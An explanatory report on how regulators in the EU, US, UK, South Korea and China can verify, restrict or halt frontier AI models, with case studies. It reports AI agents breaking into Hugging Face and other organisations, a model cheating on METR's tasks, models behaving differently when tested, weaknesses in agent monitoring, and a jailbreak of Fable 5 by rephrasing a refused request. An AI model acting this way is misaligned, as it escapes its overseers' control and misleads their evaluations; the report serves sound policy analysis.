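# Regulators' powers to publicise or halt frontier AI deployments they cannot fully verify

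## What can regulators check about a frontier AI model, and what can they not?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In late 2026 the term covers systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each law on frontier models sets its own test for which models count, such as the computing power used in training or the developer's revenue. Deploying a model means making it available for use by the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff.

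Governments worry that people will use frontier AI models to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. They also worry that the models will act outside the limits their developers set. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during OpenAI's safety testing. To act on these worries, a regulator needs to verify the developer's claims, which means checking them against evidence the developer does not control. Much of what outsiders knew about frontier models in 2026 had not been checked in this way.

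### Who does the testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that studies what models can do in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology, often before release. It began building its team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. It describes its arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary collaborations. In mid-2025 the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether Britain would make testing before deployment mandatory. In her written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she promised AI legislation and pointed to AISI's work.

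The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Its announced tasks include unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. As the newsletter Transformer pointed out in *The moratorium fight continues*, the announcement left out loss of control, the risk that people can no longer correct or stop a model.

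The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had legal powers to compel access since August 2026 and depended on dialogue before then. AISI had already tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, when Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026. The question of whether the AI Office had access went unanswered, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

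METR, an American non-profit, works alongside these public bodies, measuring how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It takes no payment for evaluations, but developers supply access and computing credits. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports, twelve of them produced in partnership with the developer. The three produced without company involvement all cover Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone could download. Outsiders cannot evaluate a closed model before release without the developer's involvement.

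### Where verification falls short

Access usually depends on the developer's consent. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Testers' access varies widely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of mid-2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before its answer. Other testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with a usage cap, which they soon hit.

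Developers sometimes give testers no access at all. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, which had not happened with an Anthropic model before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro repeated this account from Politico in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, without confirmation from either company. If it is right, a foreign regulator needs the cooperation of the developer's government as well as the developer.

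Testing time is also limited. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, so tests run with little time or computing power probably understate what a model can do.

Trade secrets are a separate obstacle that longer testing would not remove. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep training data private, including intellectual property and security, but point out that secrecy can also hide bad practice. An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement may see some of this material but still be unable to publish the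 evidence for a conclusion. Readers then have to rely on the evaluator's word instead of the developer's, which is a limited improvement.

Regulators therefore rely on what developers report about themselves, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does so by design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, describes a system that trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies gain powers to verify the claims. Verification matters because outsiders given access have found weaknesses that a regulator with only the companies' own accounts would have had no independent way to learn about. A METR employee and a colleague from another safety research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found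 a number of new vulnerabilities. METR had found several at Anthropic in a similar exercise earlier in the year.

Even with full access to a model, regulators face the problem that models can distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its own alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra can establish. Misbehaviour in a test still gives the regulator real evidence, but good behaviour may only mean that the model recognised the test.

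Many of the tests are also now too easy for the newest models. If every model scores 95%, regulators can't use the score to pick out a dangerous one. Harder tests exist, but they cost more. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that to build a properly difficult hacking test, he would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with hostile governments. Still, this gap looks the easiest to fix. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges in an older suite but failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges in a newer suite built on real systems.

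### Three numbers for one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, illustrates what a regulator could do with a measurement that was reported honestly but had problems. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) explains that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can run.

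The difficulty was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had run on the same test setup. METR therefore had to decide how to score a task on which the model cheated, and the result depended heavily on that decision.

| Scoring of cheated tasks | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
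|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the test's reliable range |

A confidence interval is roughly the range of values consistent with the data. None of the three methods is obviously right. Scoring a cheated task as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

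Suppose a law placed extra duties on any model with a horizon above 50 hours, a threshold invented for this example. The same data could put the model on either side of it, depending on how the cheated tasks are treated. Under METR's standard method, the whole interval is below 50 hours. If the cheated tasks are left out, the best estimate is above 50 hours, but the interval includes values far below it. If cheating counts as success, the model is far above the threshold.

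The outcome then depends on the standard of proof and the burden of proof. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before an authority or court may act. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" is a low standard, "more likely than not" is higher, and "beyond reasonable doubt" is the highest in common use. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If the regulator has to show that GPT-5.6 Sol is above 50 hours, it will probably fail at any standard higher than suspicion. If OpenAI has to show that the model is below 50 hours, it can cite the 11.3-hour estimate, but the regulator can reply that METR itself does not vouch for that number, and OpenAI would probably lose on the same evidence.

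METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these judgments on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, because its own measurement could not support them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also placed the model below the lower "High" threshold for self-improvement, but METR's published conclusion does not go that far.

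So a regulator in June 2026 could fairly have concluded that there was no sign of a sudden leap in ability, that the model broke test rules unusually often, and that this test could not support a legal threshold. The evidence was thinner on whether the model had worse tendencies that nobody had detected. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed misbehaviour, since its monitoring might then catch more serious kinds as well. But METR also warned that a later model with a much cleaner record could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish a model that behaves well from one whose problems are well hidden, and METR thinks this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

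### How independent are the auditors?

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR similarly asked people in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits.

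Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The remark carries some weight because it is an insider's admission about incentives, but it is not evidence that any auditor has softened a finding. If anything, METR's record suggests otherwise, since it published an awkward result about GPT-5.6 Sol and found gaps in the monitoring at two of the companies it depends on. METR also has its own funding, with commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

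This kind of pressure would be more likely to show in what auditors agree not to ask for. The obvious case to examine is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Platformer reported that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked on it for six days, with access that OpenAI granted voluntarily. They used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), citing the New York Times, alleged that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week of the operation, and asked it to respond.

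California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, that requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. These are private bodies that test models or audit developers. A panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom wants the state to be able to revoke the licences of auditors who lose their independence, and to consider assigning auditors to developers itself. Having the state assign auditors looks like the more important change, because auditors have less reason to please a developer that did not choose them, though it would not by itself give them more time or deeper access.

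### What an authority can do with incomplete evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the regulator's position an "evidence dilemma" because early action may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Regulators who act can choose from responses that range from mild to severe.

| Response | What the authority does | Who can still use the model |
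|---|---|---|
| Private dialogue | Asks the developer for information or changes, without publicity | Everyone |
| Official warning | States publicly that the model or a practice may be dangerous | Everyone |
| Public censure | Publishes a finding or statement that the company acted wrongly | Everyone |
| Conditions | Requires steps such as further tests, monitoring or incident reports | Everyone, while the developer complies |
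| Partial restriction | Limits who may use the model, or for what | Some users, or all users for some purposes |
| Halt | Makes the model unavailable for a time | Nobody |
| Recall | Orders the developer to withdraw a model already supplied, including customers' copies | Nobody, if the order works |

The steps are ordered by how much they interfere with the model's use, which may not match how much they harm the company. A public warning could easily do a developer more harm than a requirement to file extra reports. Conditions and partial restrictions only work if someone can confirm that the developer is complying, which raises all the same difficulties with access and self-reporting. A halt to public use is much easier to confirm, since customers will notice whether the service is running.

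Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a model can already do damage inside the company, during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face attack began that way, so an order that covered only public release would not have stopped it. A developer can obey a recall order by switching off a model that runs on its own servers. But once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot retrieve the copies that other people have downloaded.

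## Who can restrict or withdraw a frontier model today?

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to take a frontier model off a market, which it has held since 2 August 2026 under the EU's AI Act. As far as is publicly known, by late November it had used its powers over model developers only to ask questions. American agencies have no general power of this kind. South Korea and China can order companies to stop breaking their AI laws, while Britain would have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

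### From suspicion to testing in the EU

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and puts extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk", which roughly means a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Only the Commission can enforce them, through its AI Office. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but the leading models of late 2026 were released after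 that date.

Developers do not need the European Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission needs a reason to step in. The reason may come from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts recruited by the Commission. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. A simple majority of the panel is enough, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. An alert only opens an inquiry, and the Commission can also open one without an alert, for example after a complaint from a company that builds products on the model.

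The Commission normally begins the inquiry by requesting documents. Article 91 lets it request the technical documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the developer must answer it.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or bring in independent experts to do it. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Under the detailed rules in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, the Commission can demand access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. This can include every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more. The developer may not impose limits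 that materially impede the evaluation, which should rule out the usage caps that outside testers described to Axios. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

The regulation also requires the Commission to consider an expert's independence before appointing them as an evaluator, by looking at any contracts between the expert and the developer in at least the previous 12 months. This would not automatically exclude an organisation like METR, which evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement with OpenAI, but the Commission would have to weigh the relationship.

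On paper, this is far more access than AISI or METR gets by consent, but the AI Office may struggle to use it. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Better access also doesn't solve the problem of models that detect a test and behave differently during it.

### Which measures need a "serious and substantiated concern"?

Article 93 lists the measures the Commission may request from a developer. All must be "necessary and appropriate", but only one has a further condition.

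| Measure the Commission may request | Further condition in Article 93 |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with the general duties, such as documentation and copyright policy | None |
| Measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |

Read literally, Article 93 oddly sets a weaker condition for its most drastic measure, withdrawing a model, than for adding a safeguard. If the Commission wants a developer to add a safeguard against a systemic risk, it must first evaluate the model and arrive at a serious and substantiated concern, but to have the model withdrawn it only has to show that withdrawal is necessary and appropriate.

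The Commission would be unwise to rely on that reading. EU law requires its measures to be proportionate, so a court would want to know why a safeguard was not enough. The Commission probably could not answer without the kind of evidence that an evaluation produces. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers as designed to escalate, with restriction, withdrawal and recall reserved for the most extreme case. The Commission will probably proceed that way, although Article 93 does not require it to try the milder measures first.

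The Commission could presumably ask a developer to limit a model to vetted customers, because Article 93 refers to restricting "the making available on the market" separately from withdrawing the model. It could also ask the developer to disable a dangerous function to reduce a risk, but for that it would need the evaluation and the serious concern. Under the Act's definitions, which cover AI systems, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also aims to return or disable what customers already have.

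The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests any of these measures. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to end a case without a finding that they broke the rules. This is useful to a regulator with incomplete evidence because it gets enforceable conditions without having to prove the danger. But the regulator has to know which conditions would work, and the developer will usually know more about that.

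### What happens if a developer refuses a "request"?

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same ceiling applies to withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. Article 101 has no lower ceiling for refused information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1%.

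The Commission cannot itself switch the model off, and Article 93 does not mention blocking access to it. A rich developer could in theory refuse to comply, pay the fine and keep selling the model. The Commission could presumably fine it again if it kept refusing, and few companies would want to defy a regulator in a market this large. Even so, the model may remain available while the case runs.

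Fining a developer could take some time, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can also see the Commission's file, subject to confidentiality rules. If fined, the developer can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The court can also review every other decision the Commission takes under the EU's AI Act, according to *Recital 169*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

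Article 94 gives developers further rights, taken from the EU's general law on product inspections. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

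### The emergency power

The implementing regulation contains a stronger power that is easy to miss among rules about page limits and electronic signatures. Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures, meaning temporary measures made before it has finally decided the facts. They can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission may issue such an order before it opens proceedings for a fine, if two conditions hold:

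- The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.
- The Commission has made a "prima facie" finding that the developer infringed the Act, which means that the evidence appears sufficient at first sight.

This comes closest to a power to halt a model on incomplete evidence. It requires much less proof than a final decision, and the regulation uses the word "order" where Article 93 uses "request".

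The need to show an infringement limits what the Commission can do, however. Suppose a developer did every assessment the Act requires and reported everything honestly, and then a danger appeared that nobody had foreseen. The Commission might have good evidence of danger but none of a breach, and it would have to fall back on Article 93, which does not expressly require a breach. If a developer instead failed to report an incident, the Commission might establish a prima facie infringement quite easily even while the danger remained uncertain, because a missing report is much easier to prove than a hidden capability. It would still need to show urgency.

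A developer might also argue that the emergency power is invalid. The Commission based its regulation on two provisions of the Act, which authorise it to set out arrangements for evaluations and procedures for fines. Neither mentions interim orders to keep a model off the market. The Commission could reply that urgent measures are a normal part of such proceedings, and that the Act was plainly meant to let it restrict models. The objection seems serious enough to give the Commission reason to prefer Article 93 unless it had very little time. It is also less clear which ground for a fine would cover disobeying an interim order, because Article 101 lists measures requested under Article 93 but not interim orders.

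### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and says it may turn to formal powers if those discussions are not sufficient. Persuasion had been slow with Claude Mythos Preview. The EU sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

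The hacking incidents of summer 2026 came just before the formal powers began. On 31 July, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials said they would consider whether to follow up more formally.

Within weeks, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which looks like a mistake because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

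Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. The headline figure of 30 companies is therefore a poor measure of how many developers the Commission was questioning about dangerous capabilities.

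Developers of general-purpose models that received these documents have to answer them, and the Commission can fine those that do not. The title, "Simple request for information", could mislead them because companies may ignore a "simple" request in some areas of EU law. The AI Act itself has an optional version for certain AI systems, according to Mondaq, but Article 91 has none for general-purpose models.

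In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, publicly discussed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerning the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. These may be the same safety requests that were made in August, since Virkkunen's description of the topics closely matches them.

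Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test. The Commission could argue that a developer with a systemic-risk model on the market must manage risks throughout its work on that model. That argument is stronger if the tested model was also on the market than if it was unreleased. If the argument fails, the EU's power to withdraw models would not cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened.

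In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter to the European Council, civil society groups urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, removal from the market and fines followed the requests, which suggests that the Commission had not publicly taken any of these steps. Three months of questions is not unusually slow for a new regulator, but it shows that the early stages alone can last longer than the time between frontier model releases.

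National authorities in the EU can act separately, under data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation lets them temporarily or permanently ban the processing of personal data, and a chatbot cannot operate normally without processing its users' data. In urgent cases, an authority may adopt measures for its own country for up to three months. The authority must base any action on a threat to people's data rights, so this power is poorly suited to restricting a model that might help someone make a weapon.

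### What can American authorities do instead of a halt?

No general federal statute lets an agency withdraw a frontier model because it is dangerous, but Congress has created such powers for particular products. The Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a medical device that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order the recall of a car with a safety defect. Either agency could act against a product that contains an AI model, but the order would cover only the device or car, and the model would remain available for other uses.

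The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader authority over business and can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can issue an order after its own proceedings or ask a court for an injunction. This test suits a chatbot that harms its own users much better than an attack on a third party's network, and using it to withdraw a whole model would stretch the law.

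Export controls can limit which foreign customers and countries receive a technology, and the government used them on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Because they are a tool of foreign and security policy, they do not provide a general way to decide whether a model is safe enough for Americans to use.

The White House has otherwise relied on cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a government review of frontier models, which developers join voluntarily. Rewording the order would not be enough to make the review compulsory, because a president can direct federal agencies by executive order but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to command a private company. The Supreme Court applied that principle in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without such authority.

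On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so it would give the government no power to stop a model even if an auditor found a serious danger. The FTC might bring a deception claim against a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, but the claim would concern the broken promise rather than any danger from the model.

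Voluntary arrangements can still have practical force, because a company that wants federal contracts or export licences has reasons to agree when officials ask it to delay a model. Such a delay could restrict the model as effectively as an order, but there would be no published reasons and no decision that anyone could easily challenge in court.

The states have written binding laws, but these regulate what developers disclose and how they manage risk. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The last duty extends to systems that no customer has seen. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. If a developer's framework commits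 it to holding back a model above some level of danger, California can seek a penalty for breaking that commitment, but SB 53 gives officials no power to withdraw the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois' SB 315 also relies on duties for developers rather than a power to halt deployment.

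A penalty of $1 million is small for a company earning tens of billions of dollars a year. These laws are more useful for the evidence they produce, which could support a public warning, a lawsuit or a later statute.

### Britain, South Korea and China

Britain has no statute on frontier models, and AISI cannot compel a developer to do anything. Other regulators have powers that might apply to a particular service. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully, and the company can appeal to a tribunal.

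The Online Safety Act 2023 goes further in one respect, because it allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to ask a court to order internet providers to block an online service. Ofcom can also ask the court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop working with the service. The court can grant a temporary order if the service is probably breaching its duties and the risk of harm is too serious to wait for a full finding. This resembles the EU's emergency power, except that a judge decides. As passed, the Act covers search engines and services on which users share content, so it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot fits one of those categories. The Act regulates harmful content, so a service would not breach it merely because its model could hack a power station.

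South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates powerful models directly. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science minister. Article 40 lets the minister investigate a suspected violation, demand documents and send officials to inspect the company's premises. A minister who finds a violation may order whatever measures are necessary to stop or correct it.

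The order has to address the violation, so the minister could impose partial restrictions but might not be able to order a complete halt. If a company had released a model without assessing its risks, the minister could argue that it must suspend the service until it has done so. The company would reply that it can correct the violation by doing the assessment while the service continues. The fine for refusing an order is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), so a wealthy developer would have more to fear from bad publicity. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would start imposing fines.

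China has the most direct control over services offered to its public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government can therefore object before such a service launches, and the company has to supply the evidence. After launch, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments can inspect the service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms.

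Where other Chinese laws provide no penalty, Article 21 of the measures lets the authorities issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The measures set no standard of proof and do not define "serious", which gives officials wide discretion. They also provide for steps short of suspension, since a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it and retrain or adjust the model. The Cyberspace Administration can have other bodies take technical measures against services from abroad, which in practice means blocking them.

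The Chinese measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A model still in internal testing is therefore outside these rules, and other laws would have to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

| Jurisdiction | Who decides | Evidence required | Is a partial restriction possible? | Main consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
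| EU, Article 93 request | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate"; "serious and substantiated concern" for risk-reduction measures only | Yes | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, interim order | European Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement | Probably | Unclear, since Article 101 does not mention interim orders |
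| US, federal | No agency has a general power over models | Depends on the product or consumer law used | Yes, for particular products, practices or exports | Depends on the law used; none for declining the voluntary review |
| California and New York | Attorney general seeks penalties in court | Violation of a disclosure, reporting or safety-framework duty | These laws create no power to restrict a model | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
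| United Kingdom | Information Commissioner, or a court at Ofcom's request | Breach of data or online safety law; a probable breach for urgent blocking | Yes, for a service or a use of data | Fines or blocking |
| South Korea | Science minister | Finding that the company violated the AI Basic Act | Yes | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| China | Cyberspace Administration and other departments | Violation, plus refusal to correct it or "serious" circumstances for a suspension | Yes | Suspension of the service; blocking if it is foreign |

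## What happened when governments stopped AI systems already in use?

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's frontier models off the market, although no federal statute gives it a general power to do that. It used export controls, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. The licence requirement was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Authorities in Europe and Asia had already stopped AI services, but mainly over privacy and sexual images.

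Most of the public technical detail about the case comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models back on sale. The government's account comes from the commerce secretary's letters, one official's testimony to Congress and remarks by mostly anonymous officials.

### The release and the Amazon report

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some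 way from anything dangerous.

Anthropic gave the government notice of the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic itself went further and claimed it had explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, as reported in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An administration official responded that Anthropic knew someone could jailbreak the model (get past its safeguards) and released it anyway.

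Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak within days. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read their report after Anthropic shared it with her. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test whether a repair works.

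Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Anthropic later gave a slightly less reassuring account, in which the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw in one case. The company's first statement, on 12 June, had described only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities.

Amazon told Anthropic what it had found. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a White House call about another matter, and officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

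Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denied that this dispute influenced the decision on Fable 5.

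### How did an order about foreign nationals stop the models for everyone?

The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to act. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the "national security threat" any further.

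Sacks alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source close to the company denied any refusal (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts could describe the same conversation. Anthropic did argue that the finding was minor, and an official who wanted the model down that afternoon might well have taken that as a refusal.

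Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. A letter of this kind privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence services might use. He did not explain why the models needed restricting, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report.

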